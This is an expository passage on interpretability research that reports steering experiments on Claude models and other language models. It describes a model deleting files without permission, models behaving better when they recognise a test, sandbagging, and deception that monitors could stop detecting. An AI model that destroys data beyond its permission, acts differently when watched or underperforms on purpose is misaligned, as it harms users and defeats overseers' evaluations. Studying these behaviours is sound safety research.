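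Activation sometimes predicts the effect of an intervention. Anthropic collected sessions in which Claude Mythos Preview had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. It cut each session off just before the action and let the model continue under different kinds of steering. Steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards negative emotions, or towards traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", made it deliberate more and take fewer. Consistent with these effects, directions for positive emotions were more active before a destructive action than in comparable harmless cases, and directions for negative emotions and carefulness were less active.

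These directions came from contrasting activations on different kinds of text, not from an SAE. The sign of the effect was unexpected, since few people would have looked for the cause of reckless file deletion in a representation of calm. Anthropic found the effect by steering with many candidate directions.

A latent's response to a concept doesn't reliably show even which way to steer. When Guo and colleagues made small steering edits, the probe's slope had the wrong sign for 21 to 50 per cent of latent-task combinations, depending on the model.

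The effect of intervening on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, matters for safety testing. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, the test will overstate how safe it is. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which SAE latents related to evaluations became active more often over post-training. Steering with these latents and with contrast directions reduced how often the model said it was being tested.

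Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and its effect on behaviour. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, usually without mentioning it in the text. In ordinary internal use, the figure was about 0.3 per cent (7 of roughly 2,700 turns). These figures rely on verbal descriptions of activations. A probe built from differences in average activation was noisy and agreed only weakly with those descriptions, so it's uncertain how well either method detects evaluation awareness.

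Anthropic then steered an early version of the model against three directions related to testing and monitoring, with random directions as a control. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests. The effect on deception was small, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Evaluation awareness had therefore been making the model look somewhat less willing to cooperate with misuse than it was. Researchers could have suspected this from the activations, but they needed steering to measure the effect.

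Other studies have had mixed results with the same intervention. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add type hints, optional labels for kinds of data, to its Python code mainly when it was being evaluated. Steering with a direction built from the model before this training still made it write code during evaluations as it would in deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B, but steering with SAE latents only partially uncovered sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

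Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) on two later models describes steering Claude Mythos 5 against awareness of grading. Anthropic had not tested the effects of this awareness in the earlier model. The steering changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments.

Choosing the wrong latent is most dangerous when developers use it to correct a model. If they suppress a latent that is active during deception but doesn't contribute to it, the model goes on deceiving people, and they can no longer use the latent to detect the deception. Training a model to keep such a latent inactive could have the same result. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that its monitoring had uncovered, but it never used the latents' activations as a direct training signal.
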